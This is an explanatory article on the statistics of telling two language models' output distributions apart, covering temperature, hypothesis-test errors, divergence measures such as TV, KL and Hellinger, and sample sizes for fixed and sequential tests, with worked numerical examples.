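# Telling language models' output distributions apart: sample sizes, divergence measures and what they show

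## What does it mean to tell two models' outputs apart?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It can therefore answer the same question in different ways, and its answer can match another model's. Working out which of two models wrote a text, or whether a company has changed the model behind its service, is a statistical problem because the models differ in their probabilities and the observer usually sees only a limited number of texts. The number of texts needed depends on how much the probabilities differ and on what the observer already knows about them.

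### How a model gives probabilities to whole texts

A model works with tokens, which are short strings of characters, such as a common word or a piece of a rarer one. The usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". It then replaces "dc" with e, which gives "ede". On large collections of English text, the same procedure expands an alphabet on the order of a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

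Given the text so far, which at first is only the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The program then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

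The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(end | prompt, x₁, …, xₘ)

Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of beginning its answer with "Yes" and, after "Yes", a 0.7 probability of ending the text. The answer "Yes" alone then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the longer answers that begin with "Yes" together have probability 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18.

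The product rule does not guarantee that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. At each step, their toy model writes the letter a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise starts an endless string of b's. Its finite texts have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. They also prove that this cannot happen with transformer language models, the dominant kind, so it makes sense to speak of those models' probability distributions over texts.

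Users and developers can change the distribution by setting the temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before the softmax step, a technique that *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and a higher one flattens them, so unlikely tokens come up more often (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens.

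Temperature can make two models easier or harder to tell apart. Take a question with only two possible answers, "Yes" and "No", each a single token. At temperature 1, model P answers "Yes" with probability 0.5 and model Q with probability 0.6. At temperature 0.5, P stays at 0.5 because its two scores are equal, while Q rises to about 0.69, so the gap nearly doubles. At temperature 2, Q falls to about 0.55, and the gap is half what it was at temperature 1. Because the sampling settings can change the gap without any change to the models, the comparison should be between output distributions, meaning the probabilities that a model gives to each possible output with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings.

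Not every service lets customers choose those settings. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* states that support for parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user of GPT-5 mini, a model from August 2025, quoted an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, a request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that sets a temperature still succeeds, but the value has no effect. An observer who assumes that two sources run at the same temperature may therefore be wrong.

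If the observer varies the prompts, the comparison also depends on the prompt distribution, meaning the probability of each prompt. Each draw is then a prompt together with its answer. Two models may agree on arithmetic but differ on politics, and arithmetic questions alone will not show the difference.

### The test and its two errors

In the simplest version of the problem, the source is either P or Q, and an observer has to name it from n independent draws, such as n answers to the same question, each from a fresh conversation. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) calls this the simplest scenario in hypothesis testing, the part of statistics that deals with such decisions.

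The observer can make two kinds of error. Suppose P is the reference model, the one that should be producing the outputs. A type I error is a verdict of "Q" when the source is P, which declares a difference where there is none. A type II error is a verdict of "P" when the source is Q, which misses a real difference. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference, or 1 minus the type II error rate. Neither error rate means much without the other, because an observer who always says "P" never makes a type I error but has zero power.

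The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better one model accounts for the data than the other. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under P to their probability under Q, so positive values favour P and negative values favour Q. The logarithm is convenient because probabilities of independent draws multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add. In the running example, each "Yes" contributes ln(0.5/0.6), about −0.182, and each "No" contributes ln(0.5/0.4), about +0.223. A "No" therefore shifts the total slightly more than a "Yes", so the total changes sign when about 55% of the answers are "Yes".

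With three draws there are four cases to consider:

| "Yes" answers out of three | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.064 | +0.669 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.288 | +0.264 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.432 | −0.142 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.216 | −0.547 |

An observer who says "Q" whenever the log-likelihood ratio is negative, which happens on two or three "Yes" answers, commits a type I error with probability 0.5 and has a power of 0.648. Saying "Q" only when all three answers are "Yes" lowers the probability of a type I error to 0.125, but also lowers the power to 0.216. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the log-likelihood ratio has the highest power among all tests with a given type I error. Reducing both errors therefore requires more draws or more informative ones.

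### The best verdict from a single draw

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event can be any set of outputs, such as "the answer is Yes" or "the answer contains a semicolon". TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same output. It also equals half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute differences in probability. For the running example, this gives ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1.

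If an observer sees one output and must say whether it came from P or Q, the probabilities of the two types of error add up to at least 1 − TV. *Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes on learning and testing distributions, gives a short proof. Any fixed rule amounts to a set S of outputs on which the observer says "Q". The type I error is P(S), the probability of S under P, and the type II error is 1 − Q(S), so they sum to 1 − (Q(S) − P(S)). Q(S) − P(S) is at most TV, because TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs. It equals TV when S contains exactly the outputs that are more likely under Q than under P, so the rule "say Q if the output is more likely under Q" attains the minimum. Randomising the rule does not help, because a randomised rule is an average of fixed ones.

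Now let a fair coin choose the source, so that P and Q are equally likely beforehand. The chance of a wrong verdict is then half the sum of the two errors, at best (1 − TV)/2, and the chance of a right one is at best

1/2 + TV/2

In the example, the best rule is to say "Q" when the answer is "Yes" and "P" when it is "No". Its type I error is 0.5, its type II error is 0.4, and it is right 55% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so seeing a single answer raises accuracy by five percentage points.

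The condition about even odds matters because, when one source is much more likely than the other beforehand, a single draw may not change the verdict. Suppose the source is P nine times out of ten. The probability that the source is P and the answer is "Yes" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for Q. The best verdict after a "Yes" is therefore "P", and it is also "P" after a "No". *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) treats two versions of the problem, one with separate limits on the type I and type II errors and one with prior odds and a limit on the overall chance of error. In both, the sample complexity is the smallest number of draws that keeps errors within the limits.

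Real answers are longer than one word, and an observer who records only whether each one amounts to a yes or a no discards the rest. By the data processing inequality, which *Lecture 11* also covers, passing both models' outputs through the same procedure never increases the TV between them. If the TV between the yes-or-no records is 0.1, the TV between the full texts is at least 0.1, and possibly far more. For example, if one model always wrote "Yes." and the other always wrote "Yes!", their yes-or-no records would be identical, but a single full answer would be enough to tell the models apart.

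The one-draw formula also applies to larger samples because n draws are equivalent to one draw from the distribution over sequences of n answers, as Tulsiani (2025) points out in *Information and Coding Theory*. For three draws, the table gives a TV of (0.125 − 0.064) + (0.375 − 0.288) = 0.148, so the verdict is right 57.4% of the time. Tripling the data raises TV by less than half. TV follows no simple rule as n grows, which makes it awkward for working out sample sizes.

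### The average evidence in a draw

KL divergence, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, does have a simple rule. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average log-likelihood ratio of P to Q when the data come from P. One can think of it as the evidence against Q that an average draw supplies when P is the true source. For a question with two answers the formula, which Tulsiani also gives, has two terms:

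D(P‖Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence would be about 0.0294 bits. KL divergence adds exactly across independent draws, so three draws have a divergence of about 0.061 nats and a hundred draws about 2.04 nats.

The order of the two models matters. If the data come from Q, the relevant average is

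D(Q‖P) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

The two values nearly coincide here because P and Q are similar. They can differ greatly when the distributions are less similar, and D(P‖Q) is infinite if P can produce an output that Q never produces.

With these numbers, a single answer is very weak evidence. Each draw moves the log-likelihood ratio up or down by about 0.2, but the average movement in the right direction is only about 0.02. The observer therefore needs enough draws for that average movement to stand out from the random variation. Sample-size formulas give the number required.

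### What the observer knows

All the calculations so far assume that the observer can compute the probability of any output under both P and Q, as a developer who has both models can. The developer can then calculate the log-likelihood ratio for every text, and is uncertain only about which model produced it.

Often the observer knows one distribution and has only samples from the other. For example, someone may have downloaded a model with public weights and want to check whether a company that claims to serve this model really does. The downloaded copy gives the probability of each text under P, but if the company serves something else, the observer doesn't know what it is and so can't compute a likelihood ratio. The observer instead has to test whether the source is P or differs from P by a TV distance of at least ε. The minimum gap is needed because, for any fixed number of samples, a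 different source could otherwise be too close to P to detect.

In the third situation, the observer has only samples. A customer who compares two commercial services, or last month's answers with this month's, knows neither distribution. Some services return logprobs, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, but customers cannot count on them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that the GPT-5 series generally returns an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs, though the same user did get some from GPT-5.1. Without logprobs, the observer must use a two-sample test, which is a test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

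Each situation needs a different number of samples. Knowing a distribution never raises the number, because an observer who knows it can generate samples from it and use only those. An observer without that knowledge may need many more samples. The obvious approach is to estimate the unknown distribution first, which takes on the order of k/ε² samples for k possible outputs and an accuracy of ε in TV, according to *Lecture 11*. That is manageable when the only outputs are "Yes" and "No" and k is 2, but not for ten-token texts with a vocabulary of ten thousand, where k is 10⁴⁰.

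Deciding whether samples came from P or Q doesn't require a full estimate of either distribution. In *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022) study an observer who has samples from P, samples from Q and a further batch from a source that is one of the two. They show that, for several broad families of distributions, having more reference samples reduces the number needed from the source, up to a point. *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends the problem to unequal numbers of reference samples from P and Q, as when many answers are available from an old model but only a few from its replacement.

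## How many samples are needed when both distributions are known?

An observer who has copies of both P and Q only needs to work out which one is the source. In the running example, P answers "Yes" with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.6. To keep both types of error at 1%, the observer needs about 530 answers if they choose the number in advance, or about 220 on average if they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

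### How the evidence adds up

The observer can keep a running total of the answers' log-likelihood ratios. The total rises by an average of D(P‖Q) = 0.0204 nats per answer if the source is P, and falls by an average of D(Q‖P) = 0.0201 nats per answer if the source is Q.

Under P, the standard deviation of one answer's contribution is about 0.203, ten times the average contribution. But the average of the total grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 answers from P, the total has an average of 2.04 and a standard deviation of 2.03, so there is about a 16% chance that it is negative and would wrongly indicate Q. After 530 answers, the average is 10.8 and the standard deviation is 4.7, which reduces that chance to about 1%.

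This addition works for whole answers from fresh conversations. Tokens within an answer depend on one another, so they need separate treatment.

### Why the best test uses a threshold

The Neyman–Pearson lemma follows from comparing how much each possible set of answers adds to the type I error and to the power. If the observer says "Q" on a set of answers, its probability under P is added to the type I error and its probability under Q to the power. The best test therefore says "Q" on the sets with the highest ratio of Q to P, adding them in descending order until the type I error reaches the permitted level, which determines the threshold on the likelihood ratio. Replacing any of these sets with others that have a lower ratio but the same total probability under P would reduce the power.

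Suppose the observer sees three answers and may wrongly say "Q" with probability at most 0.125. The observer could say "Q" either only on three "Yes" answers or only on none, since each outcome has probability 0.125 under P. The first rule has a power of 0.216 and the second only 0.064. If the limit is 0.2, saying "Q" on three "Yes" answers leaves 0.075. Exactly two "Yes" answers have probability 0.375 under P, so the observer can say "Q" on only a fifth of those occasions, chosen at random, which raises the power to about 0.302. This is why the general form of the lemma allows a test to randomise when the ratio is exactly at the threshold.

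### A fixed number of answers

In the example, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of "Yes" answers, so the best test is to count them and choose Q if the count is above a threshold. Under P, the count has a mean of 0.5n and a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Under Q, the mean is 0.6n and the standard deviation is about 0.49√n.

For large n, the count approximately follows a normal distribution, which has 1% of its probability more than 2.326 standard deviations above its average and another 1% as far below. For both errors to be 1%, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above P's average and 2.326 below Q's. The distance between the averages, 0.1n, must therefore equal the sum of these two margins:

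0.1n = 2.326 × (0.5 + 0.49) × √n ≈ 2.303√n

Dividing both sides by 0.1√n gives √n ≈ 23.03, and n ≈ 530. The threshold is at about 292 "Yes" answers, or 55%.

### How fast the errors shrink

The same calculation is rarely so easy for full texts. A classical result, the Chernoff–Stein lemma, instead describes what happens as n grows without limit. If the bound on the type I error stays fixed, the smallest achievable type II error shrinks roughly as e^(−nD(P‖Q)).

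The exponent D(P‖Q), or D for short, comes from a test in which the observer says "P" whenever the running total is at least n(D − c), for some small positive c. If the source is P, the total divided by n approaches D as n grows, so the type I error goes to zero. Any data on which the observer says "P" are at least e^(n(D−c)) times as probable under P as under Q. Their combined probability under Q, which is the type II error, is therefore at most e^(−n(D−c)). Since c can be as small as one likes, the exponent can be made arbitrarily close to D. The other half of the lemma is that no test achieves a larger exponent than D.

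The limit can be a poor guide to actual sample sizes. Setting e^(−0.0204n) equal to 0.01 gives 226 answers, but with that many answers and a type I error of 1%, the type II error is about 24% by the normal approximation.

The observer might also want the type I error to shrink as more data come in. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, examine a limit on the type I error that shrinks as e^(−rn), where n is the number of samples and r is a rate the observer chooses. Both errors can go to zero if r is below D(Q‖P), which is 0.0201 in the example. If r is higher, the type II error goes to 1, so the observer eventually misses almost every real difference.

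When the observer cares about both errors and wants them to shrink at the same rate, the relevant quantity is the Chernoff information:

C(P, Q) = −min over λ between 0 and 1 of ln Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ)

The sum runs over all outputs x. The smallest possible average error then shrinks roughly as e^(−nC), whatever the prior odds, because with enough data the evidence outweighs them. For the "Yes" question, C is about 0.00508, a quarter of D(P‖Q). In the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the threshold can be close to the average under P and far from the average under Q. Shrinking both errors at the same rate requires a threshold midway between the two averages. This halves the threshold's distance from Q's average, which quarters the exponent because the exponent depends on the square of that distance.

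Setting e^(−0.00508n) equal to 0.01 gives about 907 answers, well above the 530 from the direct calculation. The two differ because the exponent leaves out factors that change more slowly with n, which still matter at a few hundred answers.

### A rule for finite samples

The squared Hellinger distance gives a rule that holds for finite samples. It is

H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

and it equals 0.00506 in the example. The sum in this formula measures how much the distributions overlap, and for n independent draws the overlap is (1 − H²)ⁿ. TV has no such product rule, which is why *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the Hellinger distance in its place.

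The overlap limits the errors from both sides. The smallest possible sum of the two errors, 1 − TV, equals the sum, over all possible data sets, of the smaller of their probabilities under P and Q. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the errors add up to at most (1 − H²)ⁿ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that they add up to at least half of (1 − H²)²ⁿ. Taking logarithms, the sample complexity for an error of δ each way is of the order of

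n ≈ ln(1/δ)/H²

"Of the order of" means that the true number may differ by a constant factor that does not depend on P, Q or δ. The statement applies when δ is at most 1/4 and H² is at most 0.125, which excludes pairs so different that a single draw could be enough to tell them apart.

For 1% errors in the example, the formula gives 909 samples. The two inequalities put the true number between 318 and 908, and a bound from Bruno and colleagues lowers the upper limit to 771. The direct answer, 530, falls within both ranges.

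The rule fails when the observer needs to do only slightly better than guessing. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives a version for tests whose verdicts under P and under Q have a TV of at least 1/3, and notes that below 1/3 the number of samples needed depends on more than the Hellinger distance. Suppose P never ends an answer with a certain phrase and Q does so 1.01% of the time. The squared Hellinger distance is about 0.00506, as in the "Yes" example, and keeping errors to 1% takes about 450 answers, close to the 530 needed there. But if P and Q are equally likely beforehand, being right 55% of the time takes 11 answers when the models differ in the phrase and only one when they differ in "Yes".

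### Unequal errors and unequal odds

Falsely accusing a company of changing its model may be worse than missing a change, and changes may also be rare. Pensia, Jog and Loh found a formula for these cases in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. Let π be the prior probability of the less likely source and δ the acceptable overall chance of a wrong verdict. An observer who always names the likelier source without looking at data is wrong with probability π, so the number of draws needed depends on how far δ is below π.

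| Acceptable error δ | Order of the number of draws |
|---|---|
| Between π/100 and π/4 | π ln(1/π) / I |
| Between π² and π/100 | ln(π/δ) × the number needed for a prior of π′ and an error of π′/4 |
| At most π² | ln(1/δ)/H² |

I is the mutual information between the source and one draw, which is how much a draw reduces uncertainty about the source on average. When π is small, the initial uncertainty is roughly π ln(1/π), so the top row is roughly the initial uncertainty divided by the information in one draw. In the middle row, π′ is π to the power 1/T, where T is ln(π/δ)/ln 8 rounded down. The observer in effect solves an easier problem T times on separate data and takes a majority vote.

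The formula also applies when the type I and type II errors have separate limits, a and b. Up to a constant factor, the number of draws needed is the same as if P had prior probability b/(a + b) and the acceptable overall error were ab/(a + b). A very strict limit on type I error therefore has the same effect as a strong prior belief that the source is P.

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced the three cases with a single formula for errors up to π/16. If Q is the less likely source, first calculate

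λ = ln((1 − π)/δ) / [ln((1 − π)/δ) + ln(π/δ)]

The number of draws is then between half and twice

λ ln(π/δ) / ln(1/S), where S = Σ Q(x)^λ P(x)^(1−λ)

Suppose the source is Q one time in a hundred and the observer tolerates a wrong verdict one time in 2,000. For the "Yes" question, λ is 0.717 and S is 0.9959, so the number of samples needed is between about 260 and 1,050. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives about 720.

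Swapping the prior probabilities of P and Q can greatly change the number of answers needed. In the earlier example, Q uses a phrase 1.01% of the time and P never uses it. If the less likely source has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and the acceptable error is one in 10,000, the observer needs 227 answers when Q is the less likely source and 908 when P is. Seeing the phrase proves that the source is Q, so in the first case the observer needs only enough answers to have a 90% chance of seeing it if Q is the source. In the second case, the only evidence for P is the absence of the phrase, and that evidence has to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1 in favor of Q.

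An observer may also want to keep only a short label for each answer. Suppose n answers are needed when they are kept in full. Kazemi and colleagues show that with a well-chosen set of k possible labels, this number rises by at most a factor of order ln(n)/k, or by a constant factor if k is larger than ln(n). The best labels group answers by their likelihood ratio, so recording "Yes" or "No" may work much worse. Changing the labelling rule in response to earlier labels reduces the number of answers needed by at most a factor of about four.

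### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of draws in advance can waste samples. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces sequential testing to the US Navy's comparisons of two projectile designs in paired firings. The standard statistical advice was to set the number of firings beforehand, say at 1,000, but if one design won 90 of the first 100, the remaining 900 would add little information.

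Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds each draw's log-likelihood ratio to a running total. The observer says "P" when the total reaches an upper threshold, "Q" when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another draw.

The acceptable errors determine the thresholds. Let a be the type I error and b the type II error, and suppose that the observer says "Q" when the data are A times as probable under Q as under P. If every run that ends in "Q" stops exactly at that ratio, the total probability of those runs under Q, which is 1 − b, is A times their total probability under P, which is a, so A = (1 − b)/a. By the same reasoning, the observer says "P" when the data are (1 − a)/b times as probable under P as under Q. With 1% errors, both ratios are 99, so the thresholds are ±ln 99, or ±4.595.

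Wald's identity then gives the average number of draws. It states that the average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of draws multiplied by the average contribution of one draw. This holds as long as the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far. If the source is P, the total ends near +4.595 in 99% of runs and near −4.595 in 1%, so

average total at stopping ≈ 0.99 × 4.595 − 0.01 × 4.595 ≈ 4.503

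average number of draws ≈ 4.503/0.0204 ≈ 221

If the source is Q, dividing by 0.0201 gives about 224.

The approximation assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold, but the last draw usually takes it slightly past, which is called overshoot. One answer moves the total by at most 0.223, so the true average number of draws exceeds the approximation by at most about a dozen. Overshoot matters more for long texts, where a single answer can move the total by several nats.

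Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds do not guarantee each error rate separately, because of overshoot. The thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than a + b. Stopping at ratios of 1/a and 1/b instead guarantees both limits. For 1% errors, this means replacing 99 with 100, which adds less than one draw on average in the "Yes" example.

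Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same or smaller error rates needs fewer draws on average than the sequential test, whichever source is the true one. Individual runs can still be long, and about 4% of runs in the example take more than the 530 draws of the fixed-size test if the running total behaves like a continuous random path.

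Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving for such a path, called a Brownian motion, in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*. At 1% error rates, the sequential test needs on average 41.6% of the fixed number of samples, which for 530 is again about 220. The saving is at least 36% for any equal error rates and approaches 75% as the error rates go to zero. The limit is 75% because D(P‖Q) is four times the Chernoff information here. In practice the saving stays well below that limit, since even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about 2 in 10 million.

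Unequal error limits change how many answers a sequential test saves. Suppose the observer tolerates a false verdict of "Q" only once in a billion tests but can still miss 1% of real differences. A fixed-size test then needs about 1,700 answers. The sequential test takes about 225 on average if the source is P and about 1,020 if it is Q, because a verdict of "Q" requires much stronger evidence. Doerks and colleagues show that when the error rates are very small and very unequal, the sequential test can save almost nothing in the slower of the two cases.

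Some observers want to watch a source indefinitely and raise an alarm only if it is Q. They can drop the threshold for "P" and stop only when the data are 100 times as probable under Q as under P. If the source is P, this ratio starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the source is Q, the alarm comes after about 229 answers on average. Repeating a fixed-size 1% test after every new answer would not keep the overall probability of a false alarm to 1%, because each repetition adds another chance of one.

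### Smaller gaps

Halving the gap between the two "Yes" probabilities roughly quadruples the number of draws needed for both kinds of test. For two nearby probabilities p and p + g, the KL divergence is approximately g²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving g cuts the average evidence per draw to about a quarter.

| Probability of "Yes" under P and Q | D(P‖Q) in nats | Fixed number of draws | Sequential test, average under P |
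|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.0204 | 530 | 221 |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.00503 | 2,150 | 896 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.000200 | 54,100 | 22,500 |

An observer whose copies of the models are slightly wrong needs more samples, because the models may be closer together than their copies are. If each "Yes" probability could be off by as much as 0.02, the hardest case is 0.52 against 0.58, which statisticians call the least favourable pair. To keep both error rates at 1% even in that case, a fixed-size test needs about 1,480 answers instead of 530.

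Carefully chosen inputs can make two models' output distributions differ more. *Binary Hypothesis Testing for Softmax Models and Leverage Score Models* (Gu, Song and Yin, 2024) studies a simplified model that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and applies softmax to the result. If two such models' parameters differ by at most ε and the size of the inputs is limited, telling the models apart takes at least on the order of 1/ε² queries. Without that limit, a huge input can magnify a tiny difference in parameters until the two models almost always give different outputs, so one query is enough.

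### Why TV does not settle the number

TV gives the exact accuracy for one draw, but two pairs of distributions with the same TV can need very different numbers of draws. Gu and colleagues recall the inequalities H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H, which can be rearranged as

TV²/2 ≤ H² ≤ TV

For a fixed error rate, the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/H², which lies between the orders of 1/TV and 1/TV². If we know only that TV is 0.01, the number could be anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands.

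The "Yes" question is at the high end of this range. When the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.5 and 0.5 + TV, H² is about TV²/2, because both models often give both answers and each answer is only slight evidence for one model over the other. A pair of models is at the low end if P never produces a certain phrase and Q produces it with probability TV. H² is then about TV/2, because a single appearance of the phrase rules out P. With a TV of 0.1 and 1% errors, telling the models apart takes 44 answers in the phrase example and 530 in the "Yes" example. With a TV of 0.01, it takes 459 and about 54,100.

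## What does KL divergence measure, and where does it mislead?

KL divergence is the average evidence that one draw gives for telling two models apart. A small KL divergence guarantees that the models are hard to tell apart. When it is large, a few draws are often still not enough, because the divergence can come almost entirely from an output that the observer will hardly ever see.

### What each measure tells an observer

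TV gives the accuracy of the best verdict from one draw, and the squared Hellinger distance gives roughly how many draws are needed. KL divergence depends on direction. D(P‖Q) is large when P produces outputs that Q almost never produces, and D(Q‖P) is large in the opposite case. The direction matters when a developer trains a model Q to imitate P but Q cannot match P exactly. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) explains that minimising D(P‖Q) typically makes Q cover all of P's outputs, while minimising D(Q‖P) often makes Q concentrate on some of them.

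The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M, where M is the equal mixture of P and Q. If a fair coin decides whether an output is drawn from P or Q, this divergence equals the mutual information between the source and the output. M gives every output at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so neither P/M nor Q/M exceeds 2, and the divergence is at most ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

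The chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q), is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) over all outputs x. It equals the variance of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) when x is drawn from Q. Reweighting samples from Q by this ratio gives estimates about P, but a high variance makes those estimates unreliable.

The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If it is L, no event is more than e^L times as likely under P as under Q. For example, if some kind of dangerous answer has a probability of one in a million under Q and L is ln 10, its probability under P is at most one in 100,000.

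The table gives each measure's value for the question that P answers "Yes" with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.6. Values that have a unit are in nats.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Over independent draws | "Yes" question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | Yes | No simple rule | 0.1 |
| KL divergence, D(P‖Q) | 0 to ∞ | No | Adds | 0.0204 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | Yes | 1 − H² multiplies | 0.00506 |
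| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 0.693 | Yes | No simple rule | 0.00506 |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q) | 0 to ∞ | No | 1 + χ² multiplies | 0.0417 |
| Max-divergence of P from Q | 0 to ∞ | No | Adds | 0.223 |

TV, the Hellinger distance and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between a model's first and third versions is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. KL divergence does not. Suppose three versions answer "No" with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. The KL divergence of the first from the second is 0.51 nats and of the second from the third 0.37, but that of the first from the third is 2.76. Someone who checks only successive updates can underestimate the total change.

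Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, give a chain of inequalities that implies

2H² ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ χ²(P‖Q)

Telling P from Q at a fixed error rate takes on the order of 1/H² draws, which is at least on the order of 1/D(P‖Q). A small KL divergence therefore means that the observer needs many draws. This is only a lower bound, so a large KL divergence does not guarantee that a few draws are enough.

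### No summary separates two models better than the full output

The data processing inequality holds for all six measures, so none of them can increase when you replace the answers with word counts, classifier outputs or human ratings.

Suppose that P writes "Yes" with probability 0.5, "No" with 0.3 and "No." with 0.2, while Q's probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is 0.157 nats for the full answers, but drops to 0.0204 if the observer ignores the full stop and counts "No" and "No." as the same answer. The squared Hellinger distance falls from 0.034 to 0.005, so ignoring the full stop raises the number of answers needed to tell P and Q apart about sevenfold.

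The inequality also makes a successful detector informative about the models. Suppose a classifier wrongly says "Q" on 5% of P's texts and correctly says it on 80% of Q's. The TV between the models is then at least 0.75. Treating the classifier's verdict as a two-valued output gives a minimum for the KL divergence as well:

D(P‖Q) ≥ 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.8) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.2) ≈ 1.34 nats

An unsuccessful detector shows much less than a successful one, because it may have discarded the information that distinguishes the distributions. The inequality compares the best possible test on a summary with the best possible test on the full texts. In practice, an observer who cannot compute the probabilities of full texts may do better with a summary, such as a word count.

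### From KL divergence to TV

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a proof that the KL divergence is at least 2TV². The proof starts with the case of two possible outputs. If P gives the first output probability p and Q gives it probability q, the KL divergence equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, this is at least 4 times the integral of p − x, which is 2(p − q)². For models with more outputs, there is an event whose probabilities under P and Q differ by exactly the TV. Recording only whether that event happens gives two possible outcomes, so the KL divergence between the records is at least 2TV². By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the full outputs is at least as large.

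TV never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's inequality says nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always gives a limit below 1 if the divergence is finite:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D(P‖Q)))

The bound follows from two inequalities. The first, TV² ≤ 1 − (1 − H²)², comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second, (1 − H²)² ≥ e^(−D(P‖Q)), holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

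Here is how the two limits compare with the actual TV for repeated answers to the "Yes" question:

| Answers | KL divergence in nats | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Actual TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0204 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 1.01 | 0.933 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 6.12 | 1.75 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on total variation distance that is nearly exact for one answer but rules nothing out for 98 or more. Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is at most about √2 times as large as Pinsker's, and that the ratio is near √2 when the divergence is close to zero.

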